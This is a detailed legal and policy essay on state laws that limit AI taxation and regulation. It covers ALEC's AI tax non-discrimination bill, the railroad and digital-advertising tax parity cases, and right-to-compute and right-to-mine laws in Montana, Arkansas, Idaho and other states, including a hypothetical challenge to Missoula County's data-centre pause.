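The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 bars states and cities from imposing taxes on online business that they don't impose on similar business offline. ALEC's Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act would have states adopt a comparable rule for AI. Neither text would stop a state from requiring safety plans or audits, but any parity clause depends on which activities count as similar, and the tax cases show how courts decide that.

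### A moratorium that became permanent

The 1998 act began as a three-year moratorium. It banned new taxes on internet access, such as a tax on a household's monthly bill, and "multiple or discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce". Supporters feared that thousands of state and local authorities would each tax a young industry before anyone knew how it would develop.

Congress renewed the moratorium in 2001, 2004 and 2007, twice after letting it lapse, and then extended it for short periods. On February 24, 2016, President Barack Obama signed a law that made it permanent, as the advocacy group Citizens Against Government Waste recounts in *Maryland's Digital Ad Tax Is Overturned*. Richard Pomp, a tax professor who has written against digital advertising taxes, testified in 2025 that each amendment had also widened the act's protection. The moratorium's end date, like that of the cigarette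 advertising clause of 1965, did not return any power to the states.

Under the act, a tax on electronic commerce is discriminatory if the state does not generally impose it on "similar property, goods, services, or information accomplished through other means", though the act does not define "similar". For example, a state may tax concert tickets at 5% both online and at the box office, but it may not tax only the online sales.

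The Internet Tax Freedom Act already covers some taxes on AI, because a chatbot subscription sold over the internet is electronic commerce. But the act deals with taxes that treat online and offline business differently, while a state AI tax would usually treat AI differently from other software. The act might not help the seller if a state taxed AI programs however customers received them, and ALEC's bill is aimed at that gap.

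### Trains, trucks and barges

Tax parity clauses are older than the commercial internet. In 1976 Congress barred states from imposing a tax that "discriminates against a rail carrier", to restore railroads' finances. The railroad CSX later sued Alabama, which charged railroads its general 4% sales tax on diesel fuel. Trucking companies instead paid a fuel tax of 19 cents a gallon, and interstate barge companies paid neither tax.

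With diesel at $3 a gallon, a railroad would pay 12 cents a gallon in tax, a truck 19 cents and a barge nothing. Whether Alabama discriminated against CSX therefore depends on which taxpayers the railroad is compared with. Businesses in general pay the same 4% rate, and trucks pay more at this diesel price. Only barges clearly have an advantage.

Alabama first argued that exempting other companies from a tax does not make the tax discriminatory. The Supreme Court rejected this in 2011, in an opinion by Justice Elena Kagan (reproduced on FindLaw). Kagan reasoned that taxing one group at 4% and a similar group at 2% is discrimination, and that lowering the 2% to zero makes it worse.

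In *Alabama Department of Revenue et al. v. CSX Transportation, Inc* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered which taxpayers a company should be compared with when it claims that a tax discriminates against it. Alabama wanted to compare CSX with commercial and industrial taxpayers in general. The Court held that the right group depends on the complaint, and CSX was complaining that the state treated its competitors better. Justice Antonin Scalia gave the example of a state that offers free college to all returning combat veterans except Marines, which discriminates against Marines even though they pay for college like the general public.

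A company can't pick whichever group pays least, because the group must also be "similarly situated". That was easy to show in this case because both sides had agreed that trains, trucks and barges compete. The Court also declined to use the test from the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, under which states may tax hard-coal and soft-coal mines differently. Under that test, the railroad law would give railroads no more protection than the Constitution already does.

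A state can still defend taxing one company and not its competitor if the competitor pays a "roughly equivalent" tax of its own. Otherwise, each company could complain about the tax that only it pays. When the case returned to the federal appeals court in Atlanta, Carnes (2018), in *CSX Transp., Inc. v. Ala. Dep't of Revenue*, ruled for Alabama on trucks, because their fuel tax justified their exemption from the sales tax, but for CSX on barges. Alabama had argued that taxing barges might expose it to a lawsuit under federal law. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, *CSX Transportation, Inc. v. Alabama Department of Revenue* (2018), exposure to a lawsuit does not compel a state to grant an exemption.

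The appeals court ruled on this dispute three times and the Supreme Court twice between 2009 and 2018, although the dispute concerned a single fuel and companies that everyone agreed were rivals.

### Maryland's tax on digital advertising

In 2021 Maryland became the first state to tax revenue from digital advertising specifically. The tax applied to companies with at least $100 million in global revenue and $1 million in digital advertising revenue in Maryland. The rate rose with global revenue, from 2.5% to 10%. The state expected the tax to raise about $250 million a year for its schools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Maryland Tax Court Voids Digital Ad Tax*. Maryland has no statewide tax on newspaper, billboard or broadcast television advertisements.

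Challengers to Maryland's tax waited five years for a ruling under the Internet Tax Freedom Act that still stands. A state trial court ruled against the tax in 2022, but the Supreme Court of Maryland (2023) vacated that decision because the companies had not first gone through the state's administrative process. Federal courts refused to hear the Internet Tax Freedom Act claim because the Tax Injunction Act generally keeps them out of state tax disputes. A federal appeals court did hold that one part of the law, a ban on showing the tax as a separate line on customers' bills, violated free speech (PwC, 2025).

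The companies finally won on August 14, 2026, in three decisions by the Maryland Tax Court, which is an administrative agency despite its name. The decision in *Apple Inc. v. Comptroller of Maryland* (2026) depended mainly on the meaning of "similar". The state argued that digital advertising is a new industry because software sells the space in milliseconds and uses people's browsing history to target each advertisement. Apple argued that it is the same service as print advertising, delivered over the internet.

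The agency held hearings on the word "similar". The state's expert, the marketing professor Kenneth Wilbur, would not agree that a horse is similar to a race car, or that a taxi with a driver is similar to one without. Wilbur pointed out that some passengers care most about safety or the fare, not just about getting from one place to another. The agency thought the question might be close "in the abstract" but decided it by looking at the purpose of advertising. It reasoned that all advertising is similar under the federal act because it all tries to get people to buy or do something.

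A test based on purpose would protect much new technology, because most inventions do something that people already did another way. Under that test, an AI tutor is similar to a human one. Other courts have looked at how the work gets done. In 2023 an Arizona appeals court let the state tax payroll software sold by ADP, although the state hadn't taxed ADP when employees did the same work by hand. The court held that automation, not the internet, had changed the nature of the transaction. The Maryland agency did not reject that reasoning, but said the Arizona case was about software replacing labour rather than two kinds of advertising. A state that taxed AI services for replacing human work would therefore have a reasonable defence under the federal act, at least in courts that followed Arizona's.

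The agency also ruled against the tax on constitutional grounds, holding that Maryland was in effect taxing activity outside its borders. It compared two hypothetical companies that each earn $10 million from digital advertising in Maryland. The one with $100 million in global revenue would pay $250,000 in tax, while the one with just over $15 billion would pay $1 million. A state tax on AI would face the same objection if its rate rose with a developer's worldwide revenue or worldwide use of computing power.

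Maryland had also argued that the federal act is unconstitutional, citing *Murphy v. NCAA*, the 2018 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on states authorising sports betting. The agency answered that Congress has full power over interstate commerce but not over gambling. That answer is weak, because the Court struck down the ban for giving orders to state legislatures, not because betting was beyond Congress's power. A better answer is that the Internet Tax Freedom Act gives private businesses a right to be free of certain taxes, and *Murphy* allows Congress to grant such rights. A higher court could adopt that reasoning and reach the same result.

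In a footnote, the agency suggested that it might have decided differently if Maryland had taxed all advertising alike. Washington State comes closest to this by taxing digital and non-digital advertising under its general sales tax, according to Alston & Bird's *Maryland Tax Court Invalidates Digital Advertising Gross Revenues Tax* (2026), although its exemptions for outdoor advertising could still cause trouble. TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Rulings Shift Debate to What Comes Next* (2026) carries a report that Illinois and Utah had also passed taxes like Maryland's within the past year and that officials were studying the rulings.

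The rulings ordered refunds for 2022 to Apple, Google and the streaming service Peacock. Maryland appealed in September, according to MediaPost's *Maryland Seeks To Reinstate Digital Ad Tax* (2026), so the courts may still restore the tax.

### ALEC's bill, provision by provision

ALEC's bill, which the Taxpayers Protection Alliance drafted, is much more specific than the federal act about what courts should compare. Most of its prohibitions name a comparator.

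| Section | Tax it prohibits | Comparator |
|---|---|---|
| 3(A) | A tax specifically on computing power used to develop or run AI | None |
| 3(B) | A sales or use tax only on AI that customers reach remotely | All software or digital services they reach in the same way |
| 3(C) | An additional tax on AI subscriptions | Comparable subscriptions to software or digital content |
| 3(D) | Different taxation of income from AI | Income from other digital services |
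| 3(E) | Taxing AI as a telecommunications service | All software with similar functions |
| 3(F) | Any other tax that meets the bill's definition of discriminatory | "Equivalent" software or "comparable technology sectors" |

These comparators are all digital, so a state could not defend a tax on AI by pointing to what drug makers or airlines pay. It might also be unable to use the defence that worked for Alabama's truck exemption. The Supreme Court accepted a roughly equivalent tax as a justification based on the ordinary meaning of "discriminates", but ALEC's bill supplies its own definition. The bill bans a tax that applies to AI products but not to "equivalent" software. Read literally, that would cover an AI tax even if other software were subject to a separate, matching tax.

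Section 3(A) is stricter still, because it lacks the exception in Sections 3(B) and 3(E) for taxes or classifications that apply equally to other software.

The bill defines computing power as a system's capacity to process data, "measured by factors including" processing speed, memory and energy consumption. A tax on the electricity that AI systems use could therefore count as a tax on computing power. Morabito describes the bill as also protecting data centres, but its text never mentions them. A tax on data centres would violate the bill only if the tax singled out AI.

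Section 3(D) bars a state from taxing income from AI "differently" from other digital income. Taken literally, this would also forbid a special tax break for AI companies, such as a lower rate. Courts might avoid that result, because the bill's findings are about protecting AI from unfair taxes. Section 3(C) is more carefully worded and prohibits only an additional tax.

The ALEC bill's statement that cities and counties "shall not enact" discriminatory taxes on AI appears only in a finding about "the sense of this State", and findings normally impose no duties. A company could argue that section 3 itself binds cities, because it prohibits taxes without specifying which governments it covers. A city would reply that the drafters chose to mention local governments only in the findings.

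The bill would therefore restrain few people. A later legislature could override it by passing a compute tax, and state agencies generally can't create taxes by themselves. But agencies do interpret existing taxes. Many states tax telephone service more heavily than other services, and without section 3(E) a revenue department might decide that an AI voice assistant is a telephone service. The bill would prevent that unless the department treated similar software the same way.

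No state had enacted the bill by January 2026, when Americans for Prosperity was recommending it to legislators. If a state copies the bill closely, the source should be easy to recognise because ALEC's published text and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's version share two errors. Both skip from C to E in the lettered findings, and both omit the word "of" in the same place.

### A levy on training runs

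Suppose a state charges developers $20,000 for every 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs) in any AI training run above 10²⁶ FLOP within its borders. If developers there complete two such runs in a year, of 2 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the levy applies to 700 units of 10²⁴ FLOP and raises $14 million.

The levy adds roughly 1.4% to the cost of training if a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. At those rates, 10²⁴ operations take about 694,000 chip-hours and cost about $1.4 million. The levy jumps from zero to $2 million when a training run crosses the threshold.

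Now suppose the state raises the same amount by charging every data centre above one megawatt a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. Together these data centres draw 1,600 megawatts on average, or about 14 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so they pay $14 million. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the two training runs use about 680 million kilowatt-hours.

| | Training levy | Data-centre levy |
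|---|---|---|
| Rate | $20,000 per 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.1 cents per kWh |
| Paid for the two training runs | $14 million | About $0.7 million |
| Paid for all other computing | Nothing | About $13.3 million |
| Cost of training with another 10²⁴ FLOP | $20,000 | About $970 |
| Under ALEC's section 3(A) | Prohibited | Probably allowed |

Under the bill, a state could still raise money from large computers, but not only from the developers of the largest models. The broader levy would fund schools just as well and may be fairer. It is a poor substitute if the state wants to discourage very large training runs or make their developers pay for oversight of those runs, because it charges about one-twentieth as much for the same training and raises about 95% of its money from other uses of data centres, such as video streaming and hospital records.

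A state might try to target AI developers without naming them. It could tax any single computation above 10²⁶ FLOP, whatever its purpose. Whether this would work depends on how a court reads "specifically". A judge who looked only at the text might uphold the tax even if only AI developers owed it, but one who considered its practical effect, as the Maryland agency did when it looked at who paid the advertising tax, probably would not.

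The federal Internet Tax Freedom Act would be less of an obstacle to the training levy. A developer that trains a model on its own computers isn't selling or delivering anything over the internet. Renting computers online is electronic commerce, but a levy that also covers training on a developer's own machines would not obviously put online rental at a disadvantage.

### When a fee counts as a tax

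ALEC's bill does not define "tax", so it is unclear whether a state agency could charge developers a fee to cover the cost of regulating them, including any fee under a state frontier AI law.

The railroad cases give both sides an argument. Because the 1976 railroad law also left "tax" undefined, Kagan gave the word its ordinary meaning and called that meaning "expansive", which a developer would quote. But she was choosing between kinds of tax, and she described them as ways for a state to raise revenue. An agency that only recovers its costs could argue that it is not raising revenue. The Internet Tax Freedom Act supports the agency's side, since its definition of a tax excludes fees for a specific privilege, service or benefit.

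Courts in other disputes have looked at how a charge works and given little weight to its name. In a leading case, *San Juan Cellular v. Public Service Commission* (1992), a federal appeals court considered a charge of 3% of revenue that Puerto Rico's utility regulator had demanded from a mobile phone company. Stephen Breyer, who later joined the Supreme Court, described a spectrum. At one end is a tax that a legislature imposes on many people to pay for things that benefit everyone. At the other is a fee that an agency imposes on those it regulates, either to discourage some conduct or to fill a special fund that pays for the regulation. The court held that the 3% charge was a fee.

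Under this test, whether the $14 million training levy is a fee or a tax depends on where the money goes. The levy looks like a fee if an agency spends all the money on inspecting the developers who paid, and like a tax if inspection costs $3 million and the other $11 million goes to schools. If the state set the charge high to discourage very large runs, it would be harder to classify, because Breyer counted deterrence as a regulatory purpose.

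State law can also affect whether a charge counts as a tax. In 2010, California voters amended the state constitution so that a charge is a tax unless the state proves that it fits a listed exception, such as the one for the reasonable cost of inspections. Legislators who want to adopt ALEC's bill and still let agencies recover their costs could avoid the dispute by adding a sentence that exempts regulatory fees.

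### Neutral between AI and what?

The argument for tax neutrality is that taxes should not decide which tools people use. If a state taxes AI bookkeeping software and exempts ordinary bookkeeping software, some firms will buy the ordinary software to avoid the tax even though the AI product is better, and the state will collect nothing from those sales. Businesses buy computing power to make other things, so a tax on it becomes part of the price of every product made with AI, including products that nobody meant to tax. AI training can also move elsewhere, so a state that is alone in taxing it may collect very little.

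These are good reasons to be wary of a special AI tax, and people well outside ALEC share them. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, found that neutrality was a common theme among analysts of different political views. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution warned that a specific tax on AI would slow its adoption and might still raise too little to deal with the national debt. They preferred broader reform of how the country taxes capital. The Tax Foundation favoured taxing profits from AI over penalising investment in data centres.

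ALEC's bill requires AI to be taxed like other software, but such a tax can still favour AI over workers. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy wants investment in AI and automation to be on a "roughly neutral footing" with labour. An employer who hires a bookkeeper owes federal payroll tax of 7.65% on most of the wages, while one who buys AI software to do the same work owes none. The bill would preserve that tax advantage.

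Neutrality should also apply to subsidies. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute fears that blocking data centres would send jobs and tax revenue overseas, but he would begin reform by ending their subsidies. He predicts that companies would build the centres anyway. ALEC's bill does not explicitly require neutrality in subsidies, though a court might read the word "differently" in section 3(D) that way. A state could enact the bill and still exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax.

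The case for a special tax is strongest where AI harms people who neither make it nor buy it. It might raise their electricity prices, eliminate their jobs, or leave them paying to prepare for accidents. A tax can make developers take these harms into account, as a pollution tax does, but it works well only if it falls on whatever causes the harm. Electricity use measures strain on the power grid reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to whether a model is dangerous.

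The main proposals of 2026 aim at different harms and so tax different things.

- **Tokens.** A House bill from Greg Casar would tax AI use by the token, the unit of data a model processes, at a rate linked to unemployment. The money would pay for jobs programmes.
- **Electricity.** Andrea Salinas proposed one cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres above one megawatt, ten times the rate in the example above. Salinas projects that it would raise $1.76 billion a year.
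- **Data-centre revenue.** A draft from Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, combines a tax on operators' gross receipts with an end to several federal tax breaks.
- **Company stock.** Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax of half the equity of AI companies whose AI receipts exceed $200 million.

Only the last of these uses a measure familiar from frontier AI laws, the computing power used to train a model. According to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, the bill's definition of AI services covers models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which the Commerce secretary would adjust each year. The stock paid as tax could go into a fund that makes payments to the public. Sanders pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves suggested public wealth funds. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute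 objected that a government cannot regulate companies neutrally if it owns a stake in them. This is a serious objection for safety, since strict rules on a developer would also lower the value of the government's shares.

If a state enacted ALEC's bill and later adopted these ideas without repealing it, the token tax would be the most open to challenge, because it applies to AI and not to equivalent software. The electricity tax would probably survive, since it covers every large data centre. Neither text would block a federal tax, because the Internet Tax Freedom Act restrains only states and their subdivisions, and ALEC's bill can only express a state's opinion that Congress should leave AI alone.

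## Right-to-compute laws and the crypto-mining bills before them

Right-to-compute laws are broader than ALEC's tax bill, which deals only with taxes. They apply to nearly every kind of rule and make the government prove that it needs a restriction on computers. Montana passed the first one in 2025. Its sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, was also behind a 2023 state law protecting cryptocurrency miners, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025).

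### The right to mine

Crypto miners earn digital currency by running many computers that compete to complete calculations. The computers use a great deal of electricity, and their cooling fans are noisy. A mine operated in Bonner, in Missoula County, Montana, from 2017 to 2020. After problems with its noise and energy use, the county adopted rules in 2021 that confine miners and data centres to industrial zones and require them to use new renewable energy, according to Fairbanks in *Missoula County Adopts Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers*. Employees of the mining company, Hyperblock, blamed the county's regulations for its bankruptcy, Kidston reports in *Missoula County to consider temporary ban on new data centers*.

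From 2023, supporters of the crypto-mining industry promoted "right to mine" bills, which barred local rules or electricity rates that discriminated against miners. Montana's version, codified as the Montana Legislature's *Right to mine digital assets* (2025), bars cities and counties from imposing requirements on a mining business that data centres in the area don't also face. They can't keep miners out of industrial zones, and can stop people from mining at home only through existing noise ordinances. Any mine operating by May 2, 2023, may continue even if the zoning changes.

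This law uses data centres as the comparator for miners, which suited miners in 2023, when many states were trying to attract data centres. It protects them less now. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026), a review of state and federal data-centre bills written for an environmental justice group, found that about 32% of the bills in an earlier collection created or increased incentives for data centres, compared with about 11% of those for the 2026 sessions. A Montana county can set strict rules for miners if it applies the same rules to data centres.

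### Arkansas from 2023 to 2025

Arkansas passed its right-to-mine law, Act 851, in about two weeks. Senator Joshua Bryant proposed it on March 30, 2023, according to Dunn (2023), in *Arkansas*, and it was an act by April 13, according to the bill history from BillTrack50 (2023). Its stated aim was to protect miners from "discriminatory industry-specific regulations and taxes", as quoted in Blockworks' *Arkansas Moves One Step Closer To Passing Crypto Mining Bill*. In KUAF's *A closer look at cryptocurrency mining in Arkansas* (2023), Bryant defended the act by saying that mining was no different from any other business. He accepted that somebody had to watch the industry, but thought it might benefit society.

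The act stopped local governments from imposing "a different requirement" on a mining business than on a data centre. A separate clause restricted their power to set special noise limits for home mining. Counties hurried to pass noise ordinances before the act took effect on August 1, according to Blockworks' *Time is running out for Arkansas locals to pass crypto mining noise*.

Suppose a rural county has no data centres and so has never written rules for them. A noise limit on a new crypto mine would then be a "different requirement", because data centres in the county face none. The county could still set one noise limit for all businesses, though this would also apply to sawmills and grain dryers, or it could write a rule for data centres before any exist. It would have to know about these workarounds and be confident enough to defend them in court.

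Residents complained about noise from the mines, and foreign ownership also became an issue. In April 2024, during a session mainly for the budget, the Arkansas General Assembly's *HR 1015* (2024) was a request to introduce a bill that would change local governments' authority over miners and bar certain foreign nationals from owning mines. The acts passed that spring restored local powers. The Arkansas General Assembly's *Act 174 of the Fiscal Session* (2024) also established permits for mining businesses and declared an emergency. Bryant, who had led the 2023 act through the Senate, was one of its sponsors.

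Arkansas therefore corrected its law far faster than states lifted their limits on local smoking rules. One likely reason is that residents could hear the noise from the mines, so no long epidemiological study was needed to establish the problem. Those residents also lived near each other and shared a state representative, which makes it easier to organise. Harms that build up slowly or fall on scattered people would probably not get such a fast response. A later bill on the mines' effects on water and the electric grid died in a Senate committee in May 2025, according to LegiScan's *AR SB10* (2025).

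### What Montana's law protects

Governor Greg Gianforte signed Montana's bill, SB 212, on April 16, 2025. *Right to Compute Explained*, from State Policy Network, which links free-market think tanks, credits the policy analyst Tanner Avery and colleagues with getting the bill passed.

Right-to-mine laws compare the treatment of crypto miners with that of data centres. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), SB 212, makes no such comparison. It requires government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

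The law defines computational resources as any tools or infrastructure, "digital, analog, existing, or some other form", that help someone compute, store, transmit or use information. Its examples include hardware, software, algorithms, networks and machine learning, so the law almost certainly covers AI models and the data centres they run on. Read literally, the definition also covers a filing cabinet, though courts would probably not go that far.

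"Government actions" include any law, ordinance, rule, policy, condition, test, permit or administrative practice that restricts the "common or intended use" of these resources by their owner or the owner's guests. The definition covers actions by the state, its agencies, and every county, city and town. A permit requirement that restricts use at all therefore needs the same justification as a ban. Damages in a negligence suit fit the definition less easily, because it covers only what a government entity has "enacted", and judges are not usually said to enact their rulings.

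The central sentence is also ambiguous. It applies to government actions that restrict computing, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". This could mean that every such restriction infringes those rights, or that the strict test applies only if a challenger first shows an infringement. The second reading would make the law far weaker, since courts have long allowed governments to restrict what people do with their property. The law's findings support the first reading, because they say that "any restrictions" on computing must pass the test and leave out the phrase about infringement. A government lawyer would argue for the second reading and answer that these are only findings.

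The phrase "for lawful purposes" could also cause disputes. A city that bans running a certain kind of AI program could argue that running it no longer has a lawful purpose and so is not protected. Accepting that argument would leave the right-to-compute law with no effect, so a court would more likely ask whether the purpose was unlawful apart from the disputed ban.

### Which interests are compelling

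SB 212 defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that no less restrictive means could achieve. It gives four examples:

- making sure that critical infrastructure run by AI has a risk-management policy;
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content;
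- preventing or stopping common-law nuisances caused by data centres.

The list is "not limited to" these interests, so a government can argue for others. Relying on a listed interest makes its case easier, but it must still show that its rule is necessary and narrowly tailored. For example, the interest in stopping fraud would justify a rule against AI voices that impersonate a bank, but not a ban on all synthetic voices, because a much narrower rule would stop the same fraud.

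### From a shutdown switch to a written policy

The legislature changed SB 212 considerably before passing it. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure, such as a power plant, to be able to disable the system and return to human control within a reasonable time. It would also have required them to plan for running the infrastructure without the AI, and to review and test that plan every year.

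| | Montana bill as introduced | Montana law | ALEC model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that controls critical infrastructure | Operator must be able to return to human control | Operator must write a risk-management policy | No duty |
| Testing | Every year | None required | None required |
| Interests that can justify a restriction | Public health or safety | Protecting the public | Protecting the public |
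| Fees listed as government actions | Yes | No | No |

Under the enacted version, the operator writes the policy after deploying the system. The policy must be "reasonable" and must consider a recognised framework, such as the one from NIST, the federal standards institute. A plan written to meet federal requirements is enough. The duty applies only if the AI makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the law does not define. The law exempts systems that answer questions or generate content in natural language, provided their terms of use prohibit unlawful content. That exemption is presumably meant to protect ordinary chatbots, but it could also exempt a language model that advises power plant operators, a use that a shutdown rule might reasonably have covered. The law sets no penalty for having no policy.

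Replacing the switch with a policy also changed the list of compelling interests. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI and return infrastructure to human control, while the enacted law lists only the existence of a policy. If a Montana agency required a water utility to have a shutdown switch, it could not point to the list and would have to argue from the general definition of a compelling interest. It would probably have a good case, since keeping control of a water supply is a very strong government interest. The utility could still answer that a policy is a less restrictive way to manage the risk, and that the legislature had considered a switch and dropped it.

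Two other amendments gave governments more room. Dropping "public health or safety" lets a government rely on other public protections, such as privacy. Removing "fee" from the list of government actions makes it easier to defend a charge that covers the cost of inspections, although a company could argue that paying it is a "condition" of using its computers.

### ALEC's copy and Idaho's ban

ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* copies Montana's law, with nearly the same preamble, definitions and central sentence. The model has nine sections but refers four times to "sections 1 through 7", the range that makes up Montana's law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said he had advocated a right to compute "in a broad sense" for 34 years but had no part in writing the original bill, according to the institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This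 Year*.

The largest difference is that ALEC left out the duty to write a risk-management policy, so a state that adopts the model would not require anyone to have one. ALEC kept such policies on the list of compelling interests, and an agency or city could use that item to justify its own requirement.

Idaho's Senate Bill 1067 would have gone much further than either text. It would have barred any law or ordinance with the "express or practical effect of constraining the development, training, or use" of AI (quoted in Miller (2025), *Senate Bill 1067*). According to Byte Back's *Idaho Bill Would Prohibit AI Regulation*, the ban would have applied to the state and its cities and counties, and would also have covered regulation of an AI system's "underlying algorithms or decision making processes".

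Montana lets a government defend a restriction by showing a strong enough reason for it. Idaho's general ban had no such test, so it would have blocked a rule that constrained AI however strong the evidence of harm. The phrase "practical effect" could also have covered laws that never mention AI, such as a medical-privacy law that constrains training by preventing a hospital from giving its records to a developer.

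Another clause supported the opposite reading, classifying AI as a "general purpose technology" that is "subject to all requirements applicable thereto". Miller reads the bill as prohibiting special regulation while allowing general regulation. The drafters probably meant this, though they could have said so in the ban itself. The privacy law would survive on that reading.

Center for Data Innovation's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (2025) recommended the Idaho bill, alongside Montana's law and New Hampshire's constitutional proposal, as "a useful model" for other states. The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill 1067* (2025) lists no action after February 10, 2025, three days after the bill was introduced. The next year the legislature passed a Conversational AI Safety Act by 21 votes to 12 in the Senate and 54 to 12 in the House, and the governor signed it, according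 to the Idaho Bankers Association's *IBA 2026 Bill Tracker* (2026). S1067 would have prohibited a special law for chatbots. Had it passed, the legislature could still have enacted the chatbot law, but an Idaho city could not have written a similar rule.

### New Hampshire, Ohio and Arizona

New Hampshire considered two right-to-compute measures, a constitutional amendment and an ordinary bill. A House committee voted 17–0 against the amendment in November 2025, according to the New Hampshire General Court, and the full House killed it the following January. The ordinary bill did much better at first, with a committee backing it 15–0 and the House passing it by voice vote on March 11, 2026. Legislators may have preferred a limit they could later repeal, though other explanations are possible.

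The New Hampshire General Court's *House Bill 1124* (2026) follows ALEC's list of compelling interests but fixes Montana's awkward sentence. Under the bill, no government entity shall restrict computing "or otherwise infringe upon" a person's rights without meeting the test. The word "otherwise" makes clear that a restriction counts as an infringement, so a challenger would not have to prove infringement separately. The bill also adds privacy to the rights involved.

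NetChoice, whose members are large internet businesses, supported the bill in *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (Hedger, 2026), but Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026) counts 96 submissions against it and only 11 in favour. People who submit testimony aren't a representative sample, but the margin is large. A Senate committee voted 5–0 to send the bill to interim study, the Senate agreed on May 14, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) confirms that it did not become law.

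An Ohio House committee reported an amended right-to-compute bill on June 10, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025), but the bill still needed to pass both chambers. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would bind local governments and state agencies but expressly exempts the legislature. The exemption makes explicit that the act would not stop legislators from passing later laws, such as a frontier AI law. Montana's legislators have the same freedom.

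For everyone else, the Ohio bill is stricter in some ways. It protects the "development" of computing systems as well as their use, and it applies to existing rules that a city continues to enforce. Montana's definition covers rules a government has "enacted", which might also include existing ones, but Ohio's text clearly includes them. Like Montana, Ohio would require a risk-management policy for AI in critical infrastructure, but Ohio's policy would have to conform to a recognised framework, while Montana's only has to consider one. Both texts cite an international AI standard numbered "4200". The standard for managing AI systems is ISO/IEC 42001, so Ohio's drafters seem to have copied Montana's mistake.

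Arizona took a smaller step with a law, signed in April 2025, that prevents local governments from restricting an individual's use of computing power at home. MultiState says the law is aimed mainly at crypto miners, though it also covers AI. It protects people who run models on their home computers, but not companies that want to build data centres.

### A Montana county pauses data centres

No published court decision appears to have applied Montana's law yet, but Missoula County may have created a test case. On July 9, 2026, its commissioners voted unanimously to pause new and expanding data centres for up to a year while the county updates its zoning. It was the first such policy by any Montana county, according to Montana Public Radio's *Missoula County approves one-year pause in data center development* (2026). A proposal for an AI data centre on the old mill site at Bonner had prompted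 the idea, although the landowner withdrew support for the project that week.

State law allows interim zoning only in response to an emergency. Drew (2026) reports in *Counties take different approaches to data center regulation* that the county named noise, heat, air quality, water and energy use, and that its planning director, Karen Hughes, said the main concerns were energy and water. When Kidston asked about limits on the county's power over data centres, more than a year after the Right to Compute Act took effect, Hughes was not aware of any state regulations that would restrict it.

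Suppose a company owns industrial land in the county and wants to build an AI data centre there. It sues, arguing that the pause violates the act.

The county's best defence is that the act doesn't apply, because a pause on construction restricts the use of land, and the company owns no computers there whose "common or intended use" the county could restrict. The company would reply that the act covers "infrastructure", that a data centre has no use other than computing, and that a right to own computers means little if the county can forbid every building big enough to hold them. A company that wanted to expand an existing data centre would have a stronger case, because the county would be limiting what it could do with a facility it already had.

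If the act applies, the county needs a compelling interest. Constant low-frequency noise and polluted groundwater can both be common-law nuisances, and the act lets governments "prevent" nuisances from data centres as well as stop them, so the county could act before neighbours are harmed. A compelling interest is harder to show for electricity use. Drew reports Hughes' warning that backup generation for a 37-megawatt data centre would equal the needs of all Missoula households. Heavy demand for power may raise other people's bills, but a large electricity customer is not normally a nuisance, so the county would have to argue that a reliable and affordable supply is also a compelling interest.

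The county would struggle most to show that the pause is "demonstrably necessary". It adopted the pause because it doesn't yet know which rules it needs, and it must start a study within 30 days to verify that an emergency exists. A judge who wants proof before the restriction begins may decide that the county should have done the study first.

Then the company would argue that the pause is too broad. It applies to data centres of every size and cooling method, although a small one that recycles its water may cause few of the problems the county listed. The company would say the county could instead have limited noise and water use, or judged each project under its existing rules. The county could point out that the pause lasts a year, can be extended once for another year, and doesn't affect existing operations. It could add that a data centre built before new rules take effect might escape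 them.

The pause would probably fail if a court applied the strict test in full. But a court would quite likely avoid doing so, either by treating the pause as a land-use rule outside the act or by requiring the company to show that the county had infringed a constitutional right. The pause might also end before the case does. A permanent rule limiting noise at the property line, backed by measurements, would be much easier to defend under either reading.

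The 2023 right-to-mine law bars counties from keeping crypto miners out of industrial zones, so a mine might be able to open during a pause that stops an AI data centre next door.

So far, Montanans have fought over data centres using other laws. Yellowstone County residents proposed an initiative to require approval from two-thirds of registered voters before anyone could build one. The county's lawyers doubted that it was constitutional, because the state supreme court had recently rejected a similar initiative on wind farms. A court upheld the county's decision to invalidate the initiative over a missed signature deadline, according to Drew (2026), in *Citizens group gets temporary reprieve in Butte-Silver Bow data center lawsuit*. An attorney for a company planning a data centre in the county had alerted the county to a 2025 change in that deadline. A similar deadline dispute reached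 court in Butte-Silver Bow. Commissioners there voted in September to seek their own pause on data centres, according to Thompson (2026), in *Butte-Silver Bow County commission votes to pursue temporary moratorium on data centers*.

The state legislature, which meets again in early 2027, could settle the matter before a court does. Josh Slotnick, a Missoula commissioner, warned residents that the legislature has "a proud tradition of undoing what Missoula County has done".

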